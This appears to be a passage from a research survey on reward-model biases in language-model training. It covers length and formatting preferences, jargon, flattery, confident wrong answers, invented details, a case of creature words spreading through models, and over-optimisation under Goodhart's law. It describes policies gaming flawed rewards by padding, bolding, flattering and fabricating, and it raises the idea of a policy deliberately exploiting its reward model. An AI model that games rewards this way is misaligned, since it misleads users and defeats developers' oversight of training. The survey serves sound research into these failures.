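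The correlation between length and score across prompts comes entirely from the 2 points added to every response about tax law. Because this bonus raises all the scores for a prompt equally, it changes neither the result of best-of-n sampling nor the optimal policy. A reward model can therefore show a strong correlation across prompts without having any length bias.

The correlation within a prompt removes the constant, but still mixes length with whatever usually comes with it. In the example, the penalty for extra words and the reward for extra content happen to cancel. This correlation is still the figure that matters for best-of-n sampling, which uses the reward model to choose among answers to one prompt. But it holds only for the kind of answers in the sample, and would change if a policy learned to write longer answers with no more content. Lamparth and colleagues include this dependence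 in their definition of a reward model's reliance on a feature. They fit the score as a weighted sum of features over a particular set of responses, so the weight on length depends on both the model and the responses.

Controlled rewrites come closest to showing how the reward would change if only the length changed. But the model that does the rewriting may also fix typos or tidy the layout. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this problem with sentiment, using a language model to flip the sentiment of answers from the HH dataset and then flip it back. The reward model's scores did not return to their original values, so the rewriting had changed more than sentiment.

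Their remedy is to rewrite the answer twice and compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original. Suppose the rewrite that padded the egg answer also tidied its layout, and the reward model adds 0.4 for this. The padded version then scores −0.6, and comparing it with the original, which scores 0, makes the penalty for padding look like 0.6. Rewriting the padded version back to 100 words gives an answer that is also tidy and scores 0.4. The two rewrites differ by 1, which is the true penalty for padding.

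The method works if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. The first condition is doubtful for length, because a model may invent details when it expands an answer and lose them when it shortens one. Fein and colleagues rewrote each solution once, so their figures include any side effects of the rewriting.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and score for a standard reward model trained on Skywork preference data. The paper takes this as proof that the model learned a false rule that longer is better, but differences in content between long and short responses could also produce the correlation.

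*PIKA* (2025) found an overall correlation of 0.31 between length and reward across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. Within prompts, the reward model chose the longest candidate 30.8% of the time, and the chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the main influence on the scores. That seems right, although the model did choose the longest candidate more often than the 20% expected by chance.

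The length bias is reversed in a second case, also from mathematics. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) plotted average score against length for correct-answer data and found that their baseline reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions.

The plot covers the preferred solutions to many different problems, so it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Harder problems need longer solutions, and a reward model may score those lower because it is less confident in them. Still, one of the baselines was an ordinary reward model with no length correction, so length and score may be negatively correlated in mathematics even when developers haven't overcorrected.

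### Policies trained against current reward models

A reward model that penalises verbose mathematics can still lengthen a policy's answers in conversation. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 policies on prompts from Arena conversations. Their reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, the same one that lost 7.5 points on verbose solutions. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

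| Policy and benchmark | Length before (tokens) | Length after (tokens) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,139 | 2,374 | 66.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 | 2,343 | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 737 | 1,993 | 40.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 778 | 1,670 | 50.2 | 53.5 |

Answers grew longer throughout training and at least doubled in length on both chat benchmarks. Scores mostly rose too, but the smaller policy did worse on AlpacaEval after its answers had grown to 2.7 times their original length.

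The within-prompt figures make this less surprising. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation between score and length was close to zero on mathematics problems but 0.134 on AlpacaEval's more general requests. That sounds small, but optimisation can amplify it. If length and score are jointly normal among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective raises average length by

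ρ · σ_length · σ_score / β

where ρ is the within-prompt correlation, each σ is a standard deviation, and β is the price of a nat. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 5β and lengths one of 150 words. A correlation of 0.134 then adds about 100 words to the average answer, even though length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores.

The formula also helps explain why correlations alone predicted growth so badly for Shen and colleagues, since growth depends just as much on the spread of lengths, the spread of scores and β. The formula gives a doubling only if lengths vary widely or optimisation is stronger. The correlation may also differ for Qwen3's answers, because Fein and colleagues measured it on answers from a much smaller Llama model.

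Li and colleagues attribute the growth to the reward model's bias towards verbosity, and their other experiments give this some support. When they used GRPO to train 7-billion-parameter reasoning models on mathematics and code, with rewards based on checking the answers rather than on a learned model, average length fell on three benchmarks and rose by at most about a quarter on three others. The tasks and starting models were different, though, so the algorithm may still have contributed to the growth in chat. The chat experiments show that most of the extra length was unnecessary. When Li and colleagues scaled down the reward for answers that were long relative to others in the group, the larger policy scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, about the same length as before training.

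## Formatting, wording and tone as proxies

Longer answers usually contain more information, so it is hard to say how much of a preference for them is a mistake. Formatting is easier to isolate because an experimenter can remove the bold from an answer without changing any words, and any change in the score then comes from the bold. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on reward models and a GPT-4 judge, then examined how the bias carried over to policies trained on it.

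### Bold text, lists and emojis

Zhang and colleagues first counted formats in existing preference data. In votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones contained bold text. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 picks the winners, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. They conclude that GPT-4 favors formatting more than people do. The counts alone can't establish this, because the two datasets contain different answers from different models, and stronger models may use more bold. Arena's style control is designed to separate these two explanations.

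The controlled test used 200 answers with each of six features and paired each answer with a copy that lacked the feature. The table gives the share of pairs in which a model preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. An affirmative opening is a word such as "Sure" at the start of an answer.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
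| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |

The first two models write out a verdict, and the other three give each answer a score. All five favoured bold text, but their preferences differed on nearly everything else. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to reduce several other biases. That training weakened the preference for bold text and strengthened the preference for lists.

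These percentages show how consistently a model prefers a feature, but not how strongly. A reward model that added 0.001 to the score of every answer with bold text would reach 100%, since its scores almost never tie. GPT-4 Turbo could rate a pair as a tie, and did so for 53% of the list pairs.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measured the average change in score instead. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B, on seven formatting features. Bold was the only one that raised the average score across 512 varied prompts, but lists also raised it across 64 requests for how-to guides. Readers may well want numbered steps in a how-to guide, so the preference for lists there could be partly correct.

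### How few examples it takes

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model prefer formatted answers. They took UltraFeedback, removed every answer that contained bold text or lists, and added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in format, with the formatted answer labelled as preferred.

| Share of added pairs | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
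|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The unfiltered set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. That seems very few, but the linear formula for the fitted weights, w = (2/β) S⁻¹ m, explains why they are enough. Let p be the share of added pairs, and let the bold feature be 1 if an answer has bold text and 0 otherwise. Winners then lead in bold by p on average (m_s = p), and the average squared difference is also p (S_ss = p). Since nothing else differs within the added pairs, the weight on bold is

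w_s = (2/β) · p/p = 2/β

The share of added pairs cancels out because these pairs are the only evidence about bold, and bold wins in all of them. With the real sigmoid curve, the weight on bold therefore has no upper limit. The share only affects how quickly the weight grows. Zhang and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data, which would explain why the preference for bold still rose with the share.

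A reward model trained on ordinary data would be harder to bias. About a third of the answers in UltraFeedback contain lists, so 500 pairs that all favor lists would be mixed with thousands of comparisons in which lists sometimes lose. It would be easier to bias the model toward a rare feature. Only about 1% of the answers contain emojis, and a distinctive word could be rarer still.

Zhang and colleagues found a 57.5% preference for bold without any added pairs, and concluded that deleting formatted answers doesn't fully remove the bias. But 57.5% is 115 of 200 pairs, which is only weak evidence of a preference.

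### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model with both biases for best-of-n sampling. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are small for so many samples. If format had dominated the scores, the reward model would have selected a bold answer for nearly every prompt that had one among its 256 samples. It scored the bold version higher in 83% of the pairs with identical content, but when the sampled answers also differed in content, those differences evidently affected the selection more.

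Training had a larger effect. Starting from a Llama policy that almost never used bold, they compared PPO with two forms of DPO, using the same number of prompts for each method. *Offline* DPO draws five answers to every prompt from the starting policy and trains on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. *Iterative* DPO does this in three rounds, drawing each round's answers from the latest policy.

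| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The starting policy rarely uses bold, which limits what offline DPO can learn. If bold is equally likely on every prompt, five samples at a rate of 0.37% include a bold answer for only 2% of prompts, and the reward model can't reward bold on the rest. After one round, iterative DPO had reached about the same level as offline DPO with three times as many prompts. At a rate of 4.2%, five samples include a bold answer for 19% of prompts, so the next round has about ten times as many chances to reward bold.

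It is less clear how much of this growth came from the added pairs, because the comparison has no run with an unmodified reward model. Zhang and colleagues also report that another team's policy, trained from the same starting model using iterative DPO without any deliberately added bias, used bold in 41.5% of its answers. Ordinary preference data can therefore lead to at least as much bold text as the deliberate bias did.

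The AlpacaEval scores are hard to interpret because GPT-4 judges tend to give higher scores to responses with bold text, and controlling for length doesn't remove that effect. Some of the improvement may therefore come from formatting. Scores on school mathematics changed by less than four points in either direction.

### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

Wording is harder to isolate, because changing the words can also change the meaning. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues to make pairs of responses that differ mainly in length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the jargon version includes the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the sycophantic version praises the user for an insightful question.

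Three people judged each of the 100 pairs per feature, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the same pairs. A model's *skew* is how often it prefers the version with more of the feature, and its *miscalibration* is how often it disagrees with the human majority.

Both the reward models and people strongly favoured lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of pairs, and the reward models often preferred wording that people disliked.

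A reward model can be highly miscalibrated without being biased. Suppose people and a reward model each prefer the flattering answer half the time, and their choices are unrelated. They will disagree on half the pairs, although neither favours flattery. Something like this probably happened with sycophancy, where miscalibration was about 41% but the reward models favoured flattery slightly less often than people did. The human majority is also somewhat noisy, because each pair received only three votes. The difference in skew is a better measure of bias, and it averaged 20.5 points across the five features.

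To look for the source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer had a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They argue that the reward models amplified these imbalances, but a skew near 90% toward lists doesn't necessarily show amplification. A reward model that exactly reproduced the 65.5% preference would score the answer with a list 0.64 higher, and would therefore prefer it in every pair where nothing else differed.

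Jargon is a better example of a proxy. In the training data, it may often come with expertise or detail that annotators wanted. In the rewritten pairs it comes with neither, and people tended to reject it while the reward models still rewarded it. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The opposite signs matter more than the difference in size, which Bharadwaj and colleagues summarize by describing the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences.

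The rewrites can change content as well as style. In the published example for length, the longer answer about exercise also adds a recommended duration and mentions stress hormones. The verbose versions received 60% of preferences, a modest skew that the added information may partly explain.

Reward models can treat confident wording as a proxy for correctness. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers to factual, reasoning and mathematics questions. All five of their reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. A preference for directness is reasonable between two correct answers, but it should not lead a model to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one.

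They also tested whether reward models favor agreeing with the user over being correct. They used only questions on which the model ranked the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it between 24% of the time (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% of the time (DeBERTa). So reward models that score flattery about as people do can still give too much credit for agreement.

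### Whether language-model judges share these tastes

Language models increasingly supply the preferences, as generative reward models or evaluators, so their biases matter too. *Judging the Judges* compared Markdown and plain versions of the same content, reversing the order of the answers to cancel out position bias. Four of the five judges strongly favoured Markdown, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while the fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. Every judge's preference for Markdown was larger than its preference for length.

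Two people judged 30 of these pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With so few pairs, the human figure could easily be off by ten points or more, so the difference from human judgment is convincing for the judges near 97% but much less so for the one at 73%. The human figure also fits poorly with the strong human preference for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. However, the two tests used different texts and formats, and people may like a list of separate benefits more than they like Markdown in general.

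Bharadwaj and colleagues used their own response pairs to test GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They differed from people most often on length and vagueness. Style preferences have to be measured for each judge model, since GPT-4o was close to neutral on Markdown in one study, while the older GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured bold text in another.

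*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which rich formatting and fake references swayed human judges as well as language models. Replacing a reward model with a language-model judge, or that judge with people, changes how strong each bias is but doesn't remove them all.

### The style of particular language models

Some of what a reward model responds to may be too diffuse to describe as bold text or jargon. Fein and colleagues looked for a preference for the overall style of particular language models. They calculated how probable each answer was under ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and compared each model with the rest:

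style score for model m = s_m − median of s over the other nine models

Here s_m is the log-probability that model m assigns to the answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Subtracting the median corrects for common phrases, to which all the models assign high probability. A high score means the answer is more typical of model m than of the others, whichever model wrote it.

The correlations between these style scores and rewards, measured over 4,800 answers from 24 language models, averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. But each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual styles. Such a style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in reward ranks.

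The correlation doesn't control for quality, although Fein and colleagues treat it as a bias. If one model writes better answers, answers that resemble its own will tend to be better too. The calculation also pools answers to many prompts, which inflated their correlations between length and reward.

Verhoeven and colleagues found further evidence of the effect. Their reward model favoured certain language models' answers and often got the exceptions wrong. A policy whose habits happen to match what its reward model favours could score higher without writing better answers. Fein and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why training goes better when the reward model and the policy share a base model, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

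### Searching for biases nobody has listed

All of these experiments began with a feature that the researchers already suspected, but Wang and colleagues built a search that doesn't need one. It looks for features that a reward model rates favorably and a capable language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates unfavorably.

The search handles one topic at a time, such as requests for political opinions. Six open models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model reads the answers with their scores and proposes features that seem to earn a higher reward. For each candidate feature, another language model edits answers to add it while changing as little else as possible. Two numbers then describe the candidate:

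R = average reward with the feature − average reward without it

J = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature

A candidate counts as a bias if R is above zero and J is below one half. The search keeps the candidates that best combine high R with low J, uses a language model to generate variations on them, and repeats this for several rounds, trying 320 candidates per topic. Wang and colleagues then retest the remaining candidates on new prompts, using three different models to do the rewriting so that the result is less likely to be an artifact of one model's rewriting.

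They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B. Seven of 20 topics produced 17 candidates in total, and ten of these passed a strict significance test for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest one began with a single typo in the sampled answers. The table shows how the search went from that typo to triple spaces between words.

| Round | Candidate feature | R | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
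| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps from word to word | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces instead of one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

Typos lowered the reward, contrary to the first guess, but variations on that guess led to something that raised it. The reward model also favoured triple spaces on most of the conversational topics that called for plain text.

A more worrying result came from questions about plausible events that never happened. For these, the search proposed adding a short quotation from a named official. In one example, the language model originally answered that it had no information about a newspaper, and the rewrite added a denial from an invented editor. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader problem, so they tested invented details in general. These raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the answers containing them in only 16%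 of pairs.

The two biases pose different risks to a policy. Under the optimal policy, a reward gain of 0.41 at β = 0.1 makes an answer about 60 times more probable relative to the same answer without the feature. But triple spaces never appeared in the sampled answers, so even a 60-fold increase would leave them very rare. Language models invent details much more readily, which gives training examples of the behavior to reinforce. Wang and colleagues note more generally that a policy may never learn a bias if the text it favors is too unlike what the reference policy writes.

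The choice of judge limits what the search can find. If the reward model and the judge both favor bold text, J is above one half and bold never counts as a bias. The judge also determines what counts as a fault, and some of its verdicts are debatable. For example, one of the 17 candidates was suggesting professional help to a user distressed by a conspiracy theory. The search can also miss features that are very rare or nearly universal in the sampled answers. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases, the first step found them most often if the feature appeared in a fair share of the answers but was also missing from many.

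*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose such explanations. Given two answers and the reward model's preference, the explainer proposes a behaviour that might account for the preference. A rewriter then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first change raises the score and the second lowers it. The paper used DPO to train the explainer on explanations that passed and ones that failed. For RM-Mistral-7B, the trained explainer's explanations passed both tests 43% to 45% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. More than half were therefore still wrong or impossible to confirm by rewriting.

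Fifty pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B yielded six candidate biases, including padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details and adding numerical uncertainty. One example changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%." Another adds an unsupported confidence figure of 80% to 90%. This kind of hedge differs from "I'm not entirely sure" and can make an answer look more careful than it is.

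According to a separate summary, the same reward model favours direct answers with little embellishment, which seems to contradict its preference for padding. Both could be true for different prompts. Such short descriptions leave out the conditions under which a preference holds, so they are more useful as hypotheses to test than as established faults.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for judges' biases. A larger model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to trigger a known bias, then reads the judge's explanations of its mistakes and proposes new biases. Rewriting wrong answers to trigger the new biases raised the error rate of seven judges by an average of 6.9 points on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct answers. This figure is probably too high, because the method keeps any bias that raises errors on JudgeBench and then reports the average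 increase on the same test.

Larger judges seemed to have fewer such biases. In one Qwen family, the search kept 48 biases for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 27 for the 7-billion model and 19 for the 14-billion model.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

Developers sometimes find a bias only after a policy has learned it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures, mostly in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 used the words much more.

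The increase was concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, which told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. These made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions explain part of this, and people who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more about fantasy games.

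To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it scored the outputs with those words higher on average.

This comparison doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves, because playful answers are more likely to mention a goblin and the reward was supposed to favour playful answers. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of playfulness. At first, though, the difference hardly affects what the policy learns. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, so a word can spread just because it often appears in answers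 that score well for other reasons.

OpenAI doesn't say what kind of grader gave the reward. It may have been a reward model trained on human preference data, a language model following written instructions, or something else. The case is good evidence of how a policy picks up a verbal habit from a reward, but it can't show that the habit came from human preference data.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. This would happen if training had raised the words' log-probability by a similar amount everywhere. The words would still be much rarer in ordinary answers, where they started from a lower rate, but ordinary answers make up most of what ChatGPT writes.

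The habit could then spread further, because developers often fine-tune models on answers that earlier models wrote. If the reward has made mentions of goblins more common in those answers, fine-tuning teaches the next model to mention them as part of its normal style, even if that model never receives the original reward. Its answers can then enter the next round of training data. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

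OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it still mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option.

That increase is consistent with the feedback loop, but OpenAI doesn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the reused answers. It also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 received the Nerdy reward before that reward was removed, so it's unknown how much each route contributed. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress it.

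## What optimisation does to a flawed reward

How hard developers optimise against the reward model partly determines how far a proxy such as length, bold text or a favourite word spreads through a policy's answers. Length is the easiest of these proxies to measure.

### How a small reward for length grows

Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60, and the reward model adds 0.01 to the score for every token. This is a fairly weak preference, because being 60 tokens longer raises an answer's predicted chance of winning from 50% to 65%.

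The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each length by exp(0.01 × length/β). Multiplying a normal curve by an exponential gives another normal curve of the same width with a different centre, so the whole distribution moves up by

0.01 × 60² / β = 36/β tokens

The KL divergence is the square of this shift divided by 2 × 60², or 0.18/β² nats. At β = 1, answers grow by 36 tokens and the divergence is 0.18 nats. At β = 0.1, they grow by 360 tokens and the divergence is 18 nats. The average answer is then six standard deviations longer than before, a length the reference policy would reach about once in a billion answers.

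Extra length is often useful up to a point. Suppose t tokens beyond the old average add 0.01t − 0.00005t² to an answer's true quality. The first few are worth about what the reward model adds for them, the benefit peaks at 100 extra tokens, and an answer with more than 200 extra tokens is worse than one of the old average length.

| β | Extra tokens | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
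|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 0.36 | 100 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 180 | 4.5 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 360 | 18 | 3.60 | −2.88 |

The proxy reward rises down the table, while the true reward peaks at β = 0.36 and then falls. This fall is called *over-optimisation*. A test on the reference policy's answers would give little warning of it, because on those answers the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.92 and 0.01 per token is the best straight-line fit to the true value of length.

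Best-of-n sampling moves the policy much less. Picking the longest of 16 answers adds about 106 tokens, which is close to the best increase. Adding 360 tokens would require sampling hundreds of millions of answers.

In the same example, if d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, answers grow by 85d tokens and the true reward changes by 0.85d − 0.36d².

### The founding experiment

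In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Finding the peak takes far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a 6-billion-parameter *gold* reward model as the source of true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's proxy and gold scores.

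The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d again the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as fitted constants, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

In both formulas, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first and b sets how strongly it bends back down. The best-of-n formula has the same shape as the length example, with a peak at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different curves rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

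The best-of-n formula, however, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats) after Gao and colleagues had chosen it using data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats).

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n sampling to produce the same improvement or the same damage. A policy can change in many ways that affect neither score but still increase KL, so 10 nats of KL from reinforcement learning and 10 nats from best-of-n sampling are not the same amount of optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

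Larger proxy reward models were more robust to optimisation. In reinforcement learning, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while a barely changed. More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, while four times as much new data improved it substantially.

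Policy size made little difference to overoptimisation in this comparison. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger policies.

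Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not capture mismatches between what labellers choose and what they actually want. This matters because any preference for length in the gold model counts as part of the true reward, so a policy that exploits it appears to improve. The measured decline comes only from the proxy's failure to copy the gold model, whereas a policy trained on human choices could go wrong for both reasons.

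### What later experiments added

Direct preference methods such as DPO also over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With a weak KL penalty, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

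This can happen partly because the DPO loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. It rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers but doesn't control where the rest of the probability goes, so some of it can move to poor answers that appear in no comparison.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula. The results therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall as d increases, but they don't show which formula is right. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. The largest was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO its win rate showed little or no decline.

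Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well length alone explained each policy's implicit reward, the log-ratio to the reference policy. Length explained more of it in smaller models and in models that had moved less from the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or a limited KL budget, relies more on simple features. A strong KL penalty may therefore not protect against length bias, because a policy that changes little overall may still change mostly in length.

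Neither of these papers gives a clear rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by taking the lower of two limits on the gain in average true reward. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves K nats from the reference can then gain at most σ√(2K). M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so the data can't support a gain much larger than picking the best of 2M responses would give, roughly σ√(2 log 2M).

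The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. Moving the policy further than the data support brings no reliable gain and gives it more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached in best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and a line in log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The data therefore rule out fast growth with more comparisons but hardly distinguish between √log M and log M.

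The peaks were also slightly harder to predict when the labels were noisy, as human labels are. Aouad and colleagues increased the amount of data by adding prompts, so the benefit may come partly from more varied prompts. They did not train any policies, and they assume in their theory that each response's quality is unrelated to that of any other response. Real reward models generalise from one response to another through features such as length, so they can do better than the theory allows, or be systematically wrong.

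### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur with length, often several at once.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose some answers contain more padding than others for reasons unrelated to quality, and the reward model favours padding. The highest-scoring answers will then tend to be both better and more padded than average. If quality and error are independent, normal and average zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

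s × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the noise and the true reward have equal variances, half of any increase in score is real. The score therefore overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind can't make the true reward fall, so the rise and fall in their results needs another explanation.

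They attribute the fall mainly to *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those in which the correlation was originally found. The quadratic length example is one case, because a straight line that fits well at ordinary lengths fits badly at extreme ones. The relationship can also change abruptly. If an application cuts answers off at 1,000 tokens, quality may rise with length up to that limit and then drop because longer answers lose their conclusions.

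In *causal* Goodhart, the policy changes the proxy without changing whatever made the proxy correlate with quality. For example, stronger models often write longer answers, but training a weaker model to write more doesn't make it stronger. Reinforcement learning can directly make answers longer. Best-of-n sampling is less exposed to this problem because it selects among answers that the reference policy wrote without pressure to be long.

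*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone with different aims who knows about the measure, such as a developer who exploits a leaderboard judge's preference for long answers. A policy could in principle exploit its own reward model in the same way. Gao and colleagues thought their models could not do this, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

### When a KL penalty cannot protect the true reward

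In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when a KL penalty is enough to make a flawed reward safe to optimise. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

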